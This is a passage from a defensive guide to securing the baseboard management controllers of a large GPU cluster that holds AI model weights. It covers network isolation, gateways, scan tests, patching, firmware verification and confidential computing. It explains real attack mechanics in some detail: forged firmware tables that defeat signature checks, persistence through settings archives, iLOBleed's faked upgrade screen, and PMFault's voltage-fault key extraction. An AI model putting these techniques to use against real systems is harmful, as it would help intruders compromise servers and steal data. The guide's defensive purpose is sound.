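An attacker who takes over an out-of-band switch can remove the isolation for every device connected to it. The switches therefore need the same care with passwords and updates as the BMCs, and no BMC should be able to reach a switch's login page.

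Network rules also have no effect inside a server. A server's BMC, HMC and BlueField cards are connected to one another internally, so an operator who finds one of them compromised should treat the whole server as compromised.

### The gateway for administrators

The gateway is the only entrance to the out-of-band network. It consists of a firewall, which all traffic to and from the BMCs must cross, and a server where administrators log in before they can reach a BMC.

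HPCwire (2023) describes a draft on supercomputer security by NIST, the US standards institute, in which administrators log in to an access zone before they can enter the management zone. At MIT, administrators no longer log in as root in the management zone. They run individual commands through sudo, which records who used it.

The simplest login server is a jump box, an ordinary computer from which administrators open connections to the BMCs. Anyone who takes over an administrator's session there can try to connect to all 1,250 BMCs. A proxy gives finer control because it checks each request before passing it to the BMC. Redfish has separate requests for reading data and making changes, so a proxy can let a junior administrator read temperatures but require a colleague's approval for firmware updates or boot media changes.

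The proxy can also log in to the BMC on the administrator's behalf, so administrators never see the BMC's password and can't save it on a laptop. They should log in to the gateway with their own account and a second factor, such as a hardware key.

With only one gateway, an outage would lock administrators out of every BMC, so there should be two, in different parts of the building and on separate power. The gateways should not rely on services that run on the cluster, such as its name servers or login system, because administrators may be using the gateways to repair those services. Some operators keep an emergency account for when the central login system is down. Its password should be in a safe, and any use of the account should trigger an alert.

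### Who may start a connection

A BMC answers requests and sends logs, and rarely needs to contact anything else, so the firewall should filter traffic by which side opens the connection. It can let a BMC reply to an administrator while blocking connections that the BMC opens.

| Connection opened by | To | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway or management server | BMC, port 443 | Allow |
| Gateway | BMC's remote screen and virtual media ports | Allow during approved sessions |
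| BMC | Gateway's log and time services | Allow |
| BMC | Another controller | Block and alert |
| BMC | Internet, or the office, storage or compute networks | Block and alert |
| Any other machine | BMC | Block and alert |

Some BMCs install firmware by downloading it from a file server. The operator can host the file on the gateway during the update, so the BMC doesn't need to reach any other machine. Management servers, rather than BMCs, should download updates from vendors, because an attacker could easily use a BMC's internet access to send out stolen data.

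Filtering by source address is not enough to protect IPMI. Moore found a command-insertion flaw in three vendors' firmware. In one vendor's firmware, the attacker did not have to be on the path between the administrator and the BMC, because the BMC identified the session by a predictable number and did not check where packets came from. In his sample of company networks, 29,149 devices (22%) used session numbers that were predictable or never changed. Where IPMI has to stay on, switches should discard packets whose source address does not belong to the port they arrived on.

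A compromised BMC can also attack administrators who connect to it, by recording the passwords they type or sending malicious web pages to their browsers. The risk of password theft is another reason to give each BMC its own password. Administrators should open BMC pages in a temporary browser session on the gateway, so that an attack through the page does not reach their own computers.

### Logs that can be compared

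The gateway should record who connected to which BMC, when, and what they changed. The switches and the firewall should record the connections they allow and block. The BMCs should send their logs to a collector where the administrators who use the gateway cannot delete anything.

These records are most useful when compared. Every login in a BMC's log should match a session on the gateway or a scheduled task on a management server. A login without a match means that somebody has found another way in or is using an account outside the rules. The comparison only works if all the clocks agree, which is why the BMCs need the time service.

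Routine monitoring can make important logins hard to find. A program that reads each of 1,250 BMCs once a minute makes 1.8 million requests a day. The program should have its own read-only account, so that analysts can filter out its routine requests and still notice if someone tries to use the account to change something.

Every blocked connection from a BMC deserves investigation. On a network where BMCs should contact only the gateway, an attempt to reach another BMC is either a configuration error or an attack, and the operator needs to address either one.

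### Machines that can reach every BMC

After the BMCs are isolated from each other, the machines that manage the cluster are the best targets on the network, because they still have to reach every BMC. An attacker who takes over one BMC can reach no others, but one who takes over the provisioning server, which installs operating systems and restarts machines, can reach all 1,250 and has their logins.

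If the provisioning server's BMC is on the same flat network as the compute trays' BMCs, an attacker can go from a compute tray's BMC to the provisioning server's BMC, then to the provisioning server itself, and then to the whole cluster. The BMCs of the gateways, provisioning servers and password store should be on a small separate network that neither the cluster's BMCs nor the provisioning servers can reach.

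Splitting 1,250 machines evenly among five provisioning servers with separate logins reduces the number of BMCs exposed by one break-in from 1,250 to 250. The operator then has five servers to maintain, and the split achieves little if the same administrator password opens all five. Users who submit jobs should not be able to send requests directly to a provisioning server, since the flaw in OpenStack's Ironic let users pass commands through one.

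An administrator repairing servers may need a few passwords in a day, so the password store should refuse a request for hundreds and raise an alert. It should also change a password after a person has seen it. Backups of the store need the same protection as the store, with the decryption key kept separately.

Losing the credential store would be nearly as bad as having it stolen. With the host interface closed, a technician would probably have to visit each server to reset its BMC. At ten minutes each, 1,250 servers would take about 208 hours. An encrypted offline backup avoids this, provided someone has tested restoring it.

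Vendors' remote-support links are easier to forget because another company controls one end. A storage system may keep a permanent connection to its maker, a support appliance may have logins for the devices it monitors, and a console server may have a cellular modem for emergencies. Any of these can bypass the gateway, and an attacker who compromises the vendor could use the link to enter the cluster.

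Vendor engineers should connect through the same gateway as the operator's staff. The operator can open an account for a named engineer, limited to the faulty device and a few hours, and record the session. Support appliances should be on a separate network where they can send fault reports out but cannot open connections to BMCs. If a contract requires permanent access, the operator should ask the vendor to change it, or keep that vendor's equipment off the out-of-band network.

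### What official guidance asks for

On 14 June 2023 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Harden Baseboard Management Controllers*. Its main recommendations are to harden BMC logins and settings, monitor and update the firmware, and isolate BMC connections on a virtual network (NSA, 2023). According to CISA (2023), organisations often overlook these measures. The agencies also want organisations to protect BMCs they do not use, since somebody may activate them later (iTnews, *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware*).

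The NSA's summary gives sound advice for any company with servers, but the virtual separation it describes doesn't necessarily isolate BMCs from each other. If an operator put all 1,250 BMCs on one VLAN, away from other traffic, one compromised BMC could still reach the other 1,249.

CISA had issued *BOD 23-02*, a binding order to federal civilian agencies, the day before. It covers the management interfaces of network equipment and servers, including iLO and iDRAC, that are reachable from the public internet. An agency must act within 14 days of finding such an interface or being told of one by CISA. It can restrict the interface to an internal network, and CISA recommends an isolated management network. Or it can take the option CISA prefers and put a separate checkpoint in front of the interface to approve each request.

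CISA's implementation guidance for *BOD 23-02* says the checkpoint should be separate from the device so that it still works if the device has a flaw or an attacker has taken it over. A BMC's own login page therefore does not count. In one acceptable layout CISA shows, administrators go through a jump box on a management network. In another, each small segment of the management network is behind a checkpoint, which is close to isolating each device.

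A third acceptable layout allows access from anywhere inside the organisation's network. This is too weak for a GPU cluster, because malware on an office laptop could reach every BMC. The directive covers only exposure to the internet, so a flat internal network complies. It does not apply to national security systems or to the web portals that cloud providers offer their customers.

The directive binds an AI company only where the company runs systems for a federal agency. FedRAMP (2023), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, published separate guidance on the directive two days after CISA issued it.

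Security Affairs reports that researchers found federal agencies' out-of-band devices, including Lantronix console servers, exposed to the internet despite the directive. CISA scans for exposed interfaces, but a company outside the federal government has to do its own scanning.

NIST's work is the closest to GPU clusters. The public draft of *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's general list of security controls to supercomputers, including those that train AI models. It divides a system into access, management, computing and storage zones. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* released the final version on 4 May 2026.

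The overlay contains 287 controls from NIST's moderate baseline, plus one addition, and adapts 60 of them. The control for protecting network boundaries still applies, but the draft adds no guidance specific to supercomputers, so an operator has to work out how to apply it to thousands of BMCs. The draft does add guidance on controlling the flow of information for all four zones.

Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that a system shared by several customers, as many rented GPU clusters are, may need its own overlay. Another limit is the moderate baseline, which NIST intends for systems whose compromise would cause serious harm. NIST has a high baseline for severe or catastrophic harm. The final version, by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), still builds on the moderate baseline but lets operators add to it. A lab that considers its weights a target for foreign governments should start from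 the high baseline and also isolate each controller.

### The test plan

Scans show what the network allows, which may differ from what the operator intended in the network diagrams and switch settings. Each scan below should cover IPv4 and IPv6 and the ports used by every device type in the inventory.

| Scan from | Addresses to scan | Correct result | Likely cause of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
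| The internet, on a connection outside the company | All the operator's public addresses | No controller, console server or power unit responds. The staff's remote login service may respond | A shared port, or a vendor's support link |
| The office network, including Wi-Fi and remote staff connections | The whole out-of-band range | Only the gateway's login page responds | A forgotten firewall rule |
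| A compute node, from each of its network connections | The whole out-of-band range and the node's own networks | No controller responds | A shared port, or a fault in switches that carry both types of traffic |
| One BMC's switch port | The whole out-of-band range, the management servers and their BMCs, and a test machine on the internet | Only the gateway responds, on its log and time services | Failed isolation, or a gateway that forwards traffic between BMCs |

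An empty result may only mean that the scanner was not working, so each scan should include a machine that ought to respond, such as the company's public website in the internet scan. The tester should also scan from a management server. All 1,250 BMCs should respond to that scan on port 443 and none on port 623, unless the operator has listed an exception.

Moore's OOBscan is suitable for this work. It checks 63 ports by default, including nine UDP ports. Simpler scans often leave out UDP, although IPMI uses it. Moore states that none of OOBscan's 116 checks is destructive, but the tester should still try the tool on a spare server of each model before scanning a cluster during a training run.

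OOBscan allows up to four minutes per device, so scanning 3,750 addresses could take 250 hours one at a time, or two and a half hours with 100 scans running at once. It skips devices that look like decoys, including any with 12 or more open ports. A gateway that represents several devices at one address might be mistaken for a decoy, so the tester should check the skipped addresses by hand.

On the compute node, the tester should have root access, as an intruder might. The node's own BMC may respond over the internal network link between the BMC and the host. The acceptance test for the host interface covers that response, which does not come through the out-of-band network. A response from any other server's BMC is a failure.

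Nobody should install a scanner on a working BMC. The tester can instead take a spare server out of use and move its management cable to a small computer configured with the BMC's MAC and IP addresses. The switch then treats the computer as the BMC. Testing only one port can miss faults, which often affect a single port or switch. If 2% of the ports have a fault, testing 150 randomly chosen ports gives a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty port. The tester should include at least one port on each model of switch and on each recently replaced switch.

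To test for accidental exposure, the tester resets a spare server's BMC to factory settings with the management cable unplugged and the ordinary network cable connected. The BMC should get no address on the ordinary network, and the switch should report the BMC's attempt to get one. The operator should repeat this test for each server model, since factory settings differ.

Every scan that reaches the out-of-band firewall or switches, except the one from the management server, should also trigger an alert. The tester should not warn the security staff beforehand, but should tell one manager who can call off an unnecessary emergency response. If nobody notices a scan of several thousand addresses from a compute node, an attacker's slower, quieter search would probably go unnoticed too.

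The operator should repeat the scans every month and after each change to the switches, the firewall or the gateway. If a controller responds where it should not, someone else may already have found it. The operator should therefore close the path, change the controller's passwords, compare its accounts with the expected list, and search the connection records for earlier connections by others.

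## Verifying, patching and recovering firmware

Isolating a BMC does not remove modified firmware that an intruder has already installed. Moore points out that a BMC's firmware, settings and accounts are in flash memory that the host never writes to, so they survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disks. Security researchers call this persistence. Signed updates are meant to prevent it by having the BMC refuse any firmware that its maker did not sign.

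### How a BMC checks an update

The maker signs each update with a private key that it keeps secret. Every BMC stores the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. Anton Ivanov, a researcher at the firmware security company Binarly, studied how Supermicro's BMCs do this. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, describes three steps that follow when an administrator uploads an update file:

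1. The BMC reads the public key from its own flash, where it is part of the firmware already running, and takes the signature from the uploaded file.
2. It reads a table in the uploaded file that lists the parts of the firmware, with the position and size of each. It joins the parts that the signature covers and computes a hash of them.
3. It uses the public key to check the signature against that hash. If they match, it writes the new firmware to flash.

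The BMC needs the table because the signature does not cover the whole file. For example, the signature excludes areas that hold saved settings, which differ from server to server.

The weakness is that the table comes from the file being checked. Suppose a genuine file contains a start-up program and a kernel, and its table lists both. An attacker copies both, unaltered, into unused space in the file, puts a malicious program in the original position, and supplies a new table that points to the copies. The BMC hashes the copies, gets the value that the maker signed, and accepts the file. At the next restart, it runs the attacker's program from the original position.

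Signing the genuine table does not solve this, because the attacker can keep the genuine table among the copies while the BMC reads a different one. A sound check has to confirm that the table the BMC reads is the one it hashes, and that the signed parts are in the positions from which the BMC will run them.

### Supermicro's repeated fixes

Supermicro took three rounds of updates, over a year, to build a check like this.

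| Flaw | Published | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | January 2025 | The BMC accepted a table that an attacker had rewritten |
| CVE-2025-7937 | September 2025 | The fix for CVE-2024-10237 restricted what a table could list, but the BMC still used the first table it found in the file |
| CVE-2025-6198 | September 2025 | Boards with a different table format had the original fault |
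| CVE-2025-12006 | January 2026 | The fix for CVE-2025-7937 was incomplete |
| CVE-2025-12007 | January 2026 | The fix for CVE-2025-6198 was incomplete |

Alexander Tereshkin, of NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research team, found CVE-2024-10237, which according to Supermicro affected boards from the X11 generation to the X14. He also found two memory errors in the code that examines an uploaded file (CVE-2024-10238 and CVE-2024-10239). The BMC has to process the file before it can verify it, so an attacker can use a malicious file to exploit errors in the checking code.

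Binarly found the other four flaws. Supermicro's September fixes required the table to be in a fixed position, but the BMC still did not compare the table it had read with the one it had hashed. The fix for CVE-2025-7937 also removed the restrictions that Supermicro had added in January 2025. According to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, the company reported the new bypass on 16 October 2025 and Supermicro confirmed it eight days later. The public bulletin came out on 17 January 2026.

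In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) examined the January 2026 firmware and concluded that the flaws are now fixed. On the X12STW-F board, the BMC now checks that the table it reads is the signed one. On the X13SEM-F, it accepts signed parts in only two positions, so an attacker can no longer move the genuine parts elsewhere.

He notes two remaining weaknesses. Supermicro still signs with the same keys, and on the X13SEM-F the new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, whereas the old one ran in OP-TEE, a protected environment. An attacker with root on the BMC could therefore bypass the new check.

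Someone with an administrator login can realistically get root on the BMC. In June 2026 Supermicro published a flaw, found by security testers at the GPU cluster rental company CoreWeave, that let an administrator make the BMC run unintended commands by putting special characters into its e-mail settings. Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026* (2026) lists another, CVE-2026-3821, that lets an authorised user run code on the BMC. Operators should install the updates for these flaws too, since the signature check on some boards depends on them.

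Operators who last updated in September 2025 are still exposed. The H13DSG-OM, a Supermicro board for AMD's MI300X accelerators, received version 01.05.01 for CVE-2025-6198, but Supermicro lists 01.06.10 as the version that fixes the bypass. The company also warns that some boards need an intermediate "transition" version first.

### What access the flaws need, and why their scores differ

Supermicro rates all five flaws as requiring high privileges on the BMC. In practice the attacker needs an administrator login or a login flaw that gives the same rights, or must trick an administrator into installing a malicious file. On servers whose host interface accepts updates without a login, root on the host may be enough.

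Publications give different scores for the September flaws because Supermicro changed its ratings. The scores use CVSS, a standard formula that combines how hard a flaw is to exploit with how much damage it can do. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-7937* (2025) lists an initial score of 6.6, and Arawa's *CVE-2025-6198* (2025) lists one of 6.4. Supermicro raised both to 7.2 on 25 September, the day after Binarly published its findings. It had originally rated both attacks as complex and assumed that exploiting CVE-2025-6198 required action by someone other than the attacker. The Hacker News (2025) reported the original scores. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-37085 · Supermicro · Supermicro Bmc Firmware* (2025) gives CVE-2025-6198 a score of 9.0 under an older version of CVSS.

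Even 7.2 is probably too low for a GPU cluster. Supermicro scored the damage as confined to the BMC, while Binarly expects a successful attack to give access to the host as well. Changing only that setting raises the score to 9.1. The score is also lower because the attacker needs administrator rights, but that requirement offers little protection where the operator suspects that someone already has them.

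Supermicro says it knows of no attacks that used these flaws. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), the official record for CVE-2025-6198, includes CISA's assessment that there was no known exploitation and that the technical impact would be total. GCVE reproduces a commercial threat feed's claim, made with 70% confidence, that somebody had successfully exploited CVE-2025-7937. This is weak evidence, because the claim names no victim and CISA's assessment on the same page reports no exploitation. But Binarly has published sample files that demonstrate the bypasses, so attackers no longer have to work them out themselves.

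### Checks when the BMC starts

A BMC can also check its firmware every time it starts. The checks begin with a root of trust, a component that is trusted without being checked itself and on which all later checks depend. It is usually built into a chip, where an update cannot change it. The root of trust checks the bootloader, the bootloader should check the kernel, and the kernel should check the rest of the system. If one of these programs skips its check, the BMC will run any altered software loaded from that point on.

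Supermicro's documentation advertises a root of trust for the X13SEM-F. Ivanov found that the board checked only the bootloader at start-up, so the BMC ran his altered kernel. Checking all the firmware at start-up would have stopped the kernel from running, even though the update check had failed to reject it.

Binarly had reported that Supermicro devices used test keys in some start-up checks. Supermicro replied that the hardware root of trust authenticated the firmware anyway. Alex Matrosov, Binarly's chief executive, told The Hacker News that CVE-2025-6198 showed this was inaccurate. He also criticised reusing signing keys, because one leaked key could then affect many products, and recommended at least using a separate key for each product line.

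Other makers besides Supermicro have this problem. Slides from a 2021 Black Hat talk on HPE's iLO5 list two earlier HPE flaws, one that let attackers bypass the signature check on updates (CVE-2018-7078) and one that let them bypass secure boot on iLO5 (CVE-2018-7113). In 2026, Moore found only a checksum in one vendor's update process. A checksum detects accidental damage, but an attacker can recalculate it. He also found that another vendor's firmware read its public key from a file that users could replace.

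Moore also found a way to persist without changing the firmware. Many BMCs let administrators save their settings to an archive and restore them later. One vendor's BMCs accept an unsigned archive that can contain a program, which the BMC then runs with full control at every start. He demonstrated this flaw, CVE-2026-65221, on about four generations of hardware. A factory reset does not remove the program, and an operator who checks only the firmware would miss it.

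### iLOBleed and the faked upgrade

On 28 December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported malicious firmware, which it named iLOBleed, in HPE's iLO4. Security Affairs quotes the company as saying this was, to its knowledge, the first discovery of real-world malware in iLO firmware. According to The Record, Amnpardaz had investigated several incidents since 2020 in which the attacker hid in the iLO to survive operating system reinstalls. The attacker had disguised the malware as one of the firmware's own modules.

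When an administrator tried to update an infected iLO, the malware blocked the update and displayed a false progress screen. The iLO then showed the new version number in its web console and elsewhere, so the update appeared to have worked.

A mistake in the iLO's web pages revealed the infection. HPE had changed the pages' design in later firmware, but infected controllers still showed the old design beside the new version number. IT World Canada expected the attackers to correct this quickly.

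HPE had fixed the underlying flaw in 2017, according to a copy of its advisory at BugZero, and only iLO4 was affected. But SecurityWeek reports that on most systems an attacker could reinstall an older, vulnerable version of the firmware. HPE's Gen10 servers had a setting to prevent this, which was off by default.

iLOBleed worked because a BMC's running firmware carries out its own update. It receives the file, checks it, writes it to flash and reports the result. If that firmware is malicious, the operator cannot rely on any of those steps. The public key offers no protection either, since on Supermicro's boards it is part of the running firmware.

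Version numbers are still useful for finding servers that nobody has updated. But the BMC reports its own version, so the number is weak evidence about a server that an attacker may have changed. An attacker can also alter firmware without changing its version. In Eclypsium's test on a rented IBM server, the altered copy was based on the latest genuine release.

### Checking the firmware from outside

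An independent check needs a reference hash of what the flash should contain. The operator can make one for each server model and firmware version by writing the maker's complete image to a spare server's flash with an external device, then reading back and hashing the contents. The hash of the maker's update file can't be used instead, because the file and the flash may be laid out differently.

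Settings and logs change while a server runs, so the operator should hash the fixed areas separately. The settings still need checking because of flaws like CVE-2026-65221, but it is easier to erase the settings area and re-enter its contents from the operator's own records than to search it for hidden programs.

To read the flash without running any of the BMC's software, a technician disconnects the mains power and attaches a programmer to the flash chip. This small device copies the chip's contents to a separate computer. The BMC and the host's UEFI firmware often have separate chips, and both need reading.

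This takes too long to do often on every server. At half an hour each, 1,250 servers would take 625 hours. Reading a random sample of 60 would take 30 hours, but if 12 of the 1,250 servers had altered firmware, the sample would have only a 45% chance of including at least one. A 95% chance would require reading about 275 servers. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to look for a widespread attack, but it is unlikely to find a single altered BMC. Technicians can add to the sample with little extra work by reading the chips whenever they have a server open for a repair.

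Attestation can cover every server daily. Each device reports a measurement of its firmware, usually a hash, and signs the report with a key that its software cannot read. A separate machine compares the measurement with a reference value. It also puts a new random number in each request, which the device must sign too, so an attacker cannot replay an old report.

Supermicro lists remote attestation for some of its server families, along with SPDM, a standard protocol that components use to request signed measurements from each other. It notes that certain features may not apply to all products, so the operator has to ask which ones each model supports. The operator also has to ask whether attestation includes the HMC and the BlueField cards, since a report from the BMC may not cover them. Attesting the GPUs before they receive any weights is a separate check.

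The operator also needs to know which parts of the firmware the report covers. On a board that measures only the bootloader, an attacker could replace the kernel and the report would still look correct. A tester can check this on a spare server by using the programmer to change one byte of the BMC's kernel, restarting the server and requesting a report. If the report still matches the reference, attestation does not cover the kernel on that model. If the server fails to start, its start-up checks are working.

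| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Version number from the BMC | Servers that nobody has updated | Firmware that reports a false version |
| Hash of the update file before installation | A malicious or damaged file | Anything already on the BMC |
| Attestation | Changes to the parts that the report covers | Changes to other parts and other controllers |
| Reading the flash with a programmer | Any change to that chip's fixed areas | Changes to other chips, and to settings that nobody compares |

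Hashing the update file takes seconds, so it is worth doing every time. Ivanov recommends downloading firmware only from the maker's website and comparing its SHA-256 hash with the published one. This protects an administrator from installing a malicious file, but it doesn't stop an attacker from uploading their own firmware to the controller.

### Protection against old versions

An old update still has a valid signature, so a BMC may accept it even though it contains flaws that the maker has since fixed. Anti-rollback protection is meant to prevent this. Supermicro lists it among its security features, but Ivanov downgraded an X13SEM-F from version 01.04.15 to 01.02.33. Binarly found that the board still accepted version 01.03.47 after the September 2025 fix.

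The January 2026 firmware rejects those older files on both boards that Ivanov examined because the files have parts in positions that the new check does not allow. If a future release with the new layout turns out to have a flaw, this rule alone would not stop an attacker from reinstalling it. Ivanov recommends changing the signing keys so that new firmware can reject everything signed with the old ones. A stronger design stores the lowest acceptable version in hardware and raises it after an important fix.

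Anti-rollback prevents the operator from returning to the previous version if an update causes trouble, so testing before a large rollout matters more. Where the maker lets the operator decide when to raise the minimum version, it is best to wait until the whole cluster has run the new firmware for about a week. On some servers, such as HPE's Gen10, anti-rollback is off by default and the operator has to turn it on.

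Operators can test rollback protection by trying to install the previous firmware release on a spare server of each model. The BMC should reject it over both the network and the host interface.

### A patch schedule for 1,250 servers

All the assumptions in the schedule below are illustrative. The cluster has 1,250 identical servers with eight GPUs each, plus two spares. Each server is out of use for one hour, including time for a transition version and the checks afterwards. The management software can update 50 servers at a time. Two percent of the updates fail, and each failure takes a technician 45 minutes.

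| Days | Servers | Work | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 2 spares | Check the file's hash, install it, make new reference hashes, repeat the host interface test, try to install the old version | All tests pass |
| 4–5 | 10 | Update servers that hold no valuable weights, then run ordinary jobs | No unexplained faults for a day |
| 6–7 | 40 | Update servers in different racks and from different deliveries | No more than one failed update |
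| 8–13 | 1,200 | Update 200 a night, in about four hours | No more than 2% failures each night, and no unexplained attestation result |
| 14–15 | About 25 | Repair failed updates and look for servers that were missed | Every server in the inventory accounted for |

The total is 15 days, less than the three weeks CISA gave federal agencies to deal with the AMI MegaRAC flaw. The updates use 10,000 GPU-hours, equal to one hour of the whole cluster, and handling the failures takes about 19 hours of technicians' time.

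The rollout starts with small groups to find faults while few servers are affected. If an update causes trouble on one server in 20, there is a 40% chance that the problem will appear among the first 10 servers and a 92% chance among the first 50. For a problem on one server in 100, the chance after 50 is only 39%, which is why there is also a nightly limit on failures.

The schedule suits a cluster where other jobs can continue while 200 servers are out of use. If one training job needs the whole cluster, the updates would stop all 10,000 GPUs for four hours on each of the six nights, losing 240,000 GPU-hours. Updating the last 1,200 servers in one planned outage, 300 at a time, would take four hours and lose 40,000 GPU-hours. But a problem that did not appear on the first 50 servers could then affect hundreds of machines before anyone notices.

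Supermicro published BMC bulletins in September, October and November 2025, and in January, June and July 2026. Six separate 15-day update rounds would take 90 days a year. From September 2025 to February 2026 it also published six bulletins on AMD and Intel processor flaws, many of which need new host firmware. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced updates for the BMCs and HMCs in its DGX and HGX systems in September 2025, the same month as Supermicro's bulletin on signature flaws. It makes sense to combine updates for the BMC, HMC, BlueField cards and host so that each server stops only once.

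Some flaws must be patched before the next combined round. If an attacker can exploit a flaw without logging in, the operator should first restrict access to the vulnerable service at the gateway, on the same day. On an emergency schedule, the operator could test the spares on day 1, update 50 servers on day 2 and update 400 a night from day 3 to day 5. The signature flaws belong on the emergency schedule if customers have root and the host interface is open. Otherwise the ordinary schedule is fast enough, as long as no administrator login has leaked.

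Operators may not be able to start patching when a bulletin comes out. In its January 2026 bulletin, Supermicro lists fixed versions but also says it is still testing affected products, and refers customers to the release notes. For each server that has to wait, the inventory should record the reason, a date and the person responsible. Until they are patched, these servers should not hold the most valuable weights.

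Before an updated server returns to work, the management software should check its BMC's accounts, protocols and port settings against the inventory. A successful update doesn't show that the server was uncompromised beforehand. If someone may have had administrator access to a BMC while it was vulnerable, the server also needs an external check.

### Recovering a server

If a server's firmware fails an external check, a technician should immediately take the server out of service, disconnect its mains power and unplug its management and ordinary network cables. Before changing anything, the technician should copy the contents of the flash chips. The copy may be the only evidence of what the attacker installed, and it can help find other affected servers.

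To recover a compromised BMC, the technician has to write a complete image to the chip with the programmer, then read it back and compare the two. Sending a new update through the BMC is not enough, as iLOBleed showed, and neither is automatic recovery unless the maker can show that the BMC's own software cannot write to the backup copy. Makers' update files may leave out some areas of the flash, so the operator should ask for a complete image for each model before an emergency.

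The host's UEFI firmware and the server's other controllers need the same attention, because altered firmware left in any of them might reinfect the BMC. The operator then sets new passwords and certificates, reinstalls the host's operating system, and replaces any credentials the server held, such as those for shared storage.

Some boards can't be rewritten this way, because the chip is hard to reach or the maker has locked it. On others, secret keys built into a security chip may have leaked, and the operator cannot change them. In either case, the operator should replace the board. On some servers the BMC is on a small removable module, which makes replacement much cheaper. A new board has a new TPM, so if the old TPM held the key to the server's encrypted disks, the operator will need a recovery key to read them. The replacement also needs an external check before it goes into service,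 particularly if it is refurbished.

Recovering a whole cluster is slow. If rewriting the firmware takes an hour per server, ten technicians working eight hours a day would need about 16 days for 1,250 servers. At three hours per server, replacing every board would take 47 days, and few operators keep 1,250 spares. The operator should begin with the gateways, provisioning servers and password store, because a compromised management server could attack the compute servers again as soon as they return to service.

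The number of servers to recover depends on the network. If each BMC was isolated and the connection records show no other route, the operator may need to rewrite only one server and check the machines that managed it. On a flat network, every server needs at least an external check before it holds model weights again.

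## Keeping weights encrypted from the BMC

Checking and rewriting firmware limits how long an attacker can stay in a BMC. Confidential computing aims to keep the weights secret even if an attacker controls the BMC. The processor and the GPU encrypt or isolate the memory they work in so that the machine's administrator cannot read it, and a BMC has no more access than the administrator. If this works, the BMC is no longer part of the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the weights to stay secret.

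The threat model for NVIDIA's version includes the BMC. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who controls the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor, and who can also change the GPU's configuration through the BMC, flash its firmware, or detach it and attach it to another virtual machine. The model excludes attacks on availability, so a BMC that switches off a server in the middle of a job does not violate the security guarantees.

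### Loading weights onto an attested machine

NVIDIA's GPUs cannot do this alone. They need a processor that can run a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never has. Intel calls its technology for this TDX, and AMD's current version is SEV-SNP. The owner of the weights also needs a key service, a program that holds the key to the encrypted weight files and releases it only to machines that pass a check. Loading then works like this:

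1. The BMC starts the server, and the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor load. The scheme does not rely on any of them for secrecy.
2. The hypervisor creates a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts its memory and records a hash of the software loaded into it.
3. NVIDIA's driver inside the virtual machine opens an encrypted session with the GPU. The two agree on a master secret and derive a separate key for each type of traffic.
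4. The GPU signs a report of its firmware and settings, using a key derived partly from a secret fused into the chip. A verifier in the virtual machine follows the certificates up to NVIDIA's root, checks that NVIDIA has not revoked any of them, and compares the report's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.
5. The virtual machine creates a new key pair. It sends the key service the public key and the signed reports from the processor and the GPU. The reports include a random number that the key service has just chosen, and the processor's report also covers the public key.
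6. The key service checks the reports against its own list of accepted software and firmware. If they pass, it encrypts the weights' key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.
7. The virtual machine reads the encrypted weights from shared storage and decrypts them in its protected memory. It encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU, which decrypts them inside the protected part of its own memory.

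A hostile BMC can interfere at almost every step, but most of what it can do either fails or shows up in the reports:

| What the BMC does | Effect on the weights | Would the proof reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the server off or restarts it | The job stops, and the key in protected memory is lost | Not directly, but the next start needs a new proof |
| Starts another operating system on the host | The attacker gets encrypted files and encrypted memory | No, because the reports do not cover the host's operating system |
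| Turns off memory encryption in the host's settings | The key service has no valid processor report to accept | Yes |
| Turns off the GPU's confidential mode | The change needs a GPU reset, which should erase its memory and session keys | Yes |
| Installs old processor or GPU firmware with a valid signature | Flaws that the maker has fixed come back | Only if the key service requires a minimum version |
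| Sends an old report again | The random number does not match | Yes |
| Changes the processor's supply voltage | The processor may make errors that expose a key | No |
| Runs modified firmware on the BMC itself | None directly | No |

The row on old firmware depends on how the operator configures the check. NVIDIA's verifier reads the version numbers in the GPU's report and fetches the reference values for those versions, so an old, genuine release can match them unless NVIDIA has withdrawn it. The key service has to set a minimum version and raise it after each important fix.

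The key service should also refuse virtual machines started in debug mode, which lets the host read their memory. The service has to check the virtual machine's software too, because a measured program can still have a flaw or an open login. An attacker who controls the host can reach the virtual machine's network connection and virtual console, so the approved software should not accept administrator logins through either.

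Writing anything unencrypted outside the protected memory would defeat the protection, so the virtual machine has to encrypt every checkpoint before saving it.

The other mistake is running the key service on an ordinary server. An attacker who takes over that server's BMC could copy the keys to every model without attacking any GPUs. The key service needs its own protected memory or a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them.

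### PMFault

The voltage row in the table comes from an attack on SGX, Intel's older form of confidential computing. SGX protects a small region of a program, called an enclave, from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) used a server's management path to extract keys from an enclave.

A voltage regulator on the main board powers the processor. If the voltage is slightly too low, the processor keeps running but makes occasional errors. Earlier researchers had caused such errors through a voltage control in the processor itself, and Intel responded by disabling that control and letting SGX's attestation confirm that it was off. But on the Supermicro X11SSL-CF, the regulator also accepts commands over a management bus connected to the BMC, which Intel's fix did not cover.

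Chen and Oswald found three ways to reach it. Someone with a BMC login could install modified firmware over the network. Someone with root on the host could install it through the host interface, without a BMC password. The third way needed no new firmware, because the BMC's IPMI service had a function that passed messages directly to devices on the board.

In the main experiment, an enclave computed RSA signatures while the BMC gradually lowered the voltage. RSA is a common method of signing data with a private key, and one faulty signature can be enough to calculate that key. Chen and Oswald ran 253 tests in 545 minutes. Faults occurred in 194 tests, and 66 tests (26% of the total) revealed the private key.

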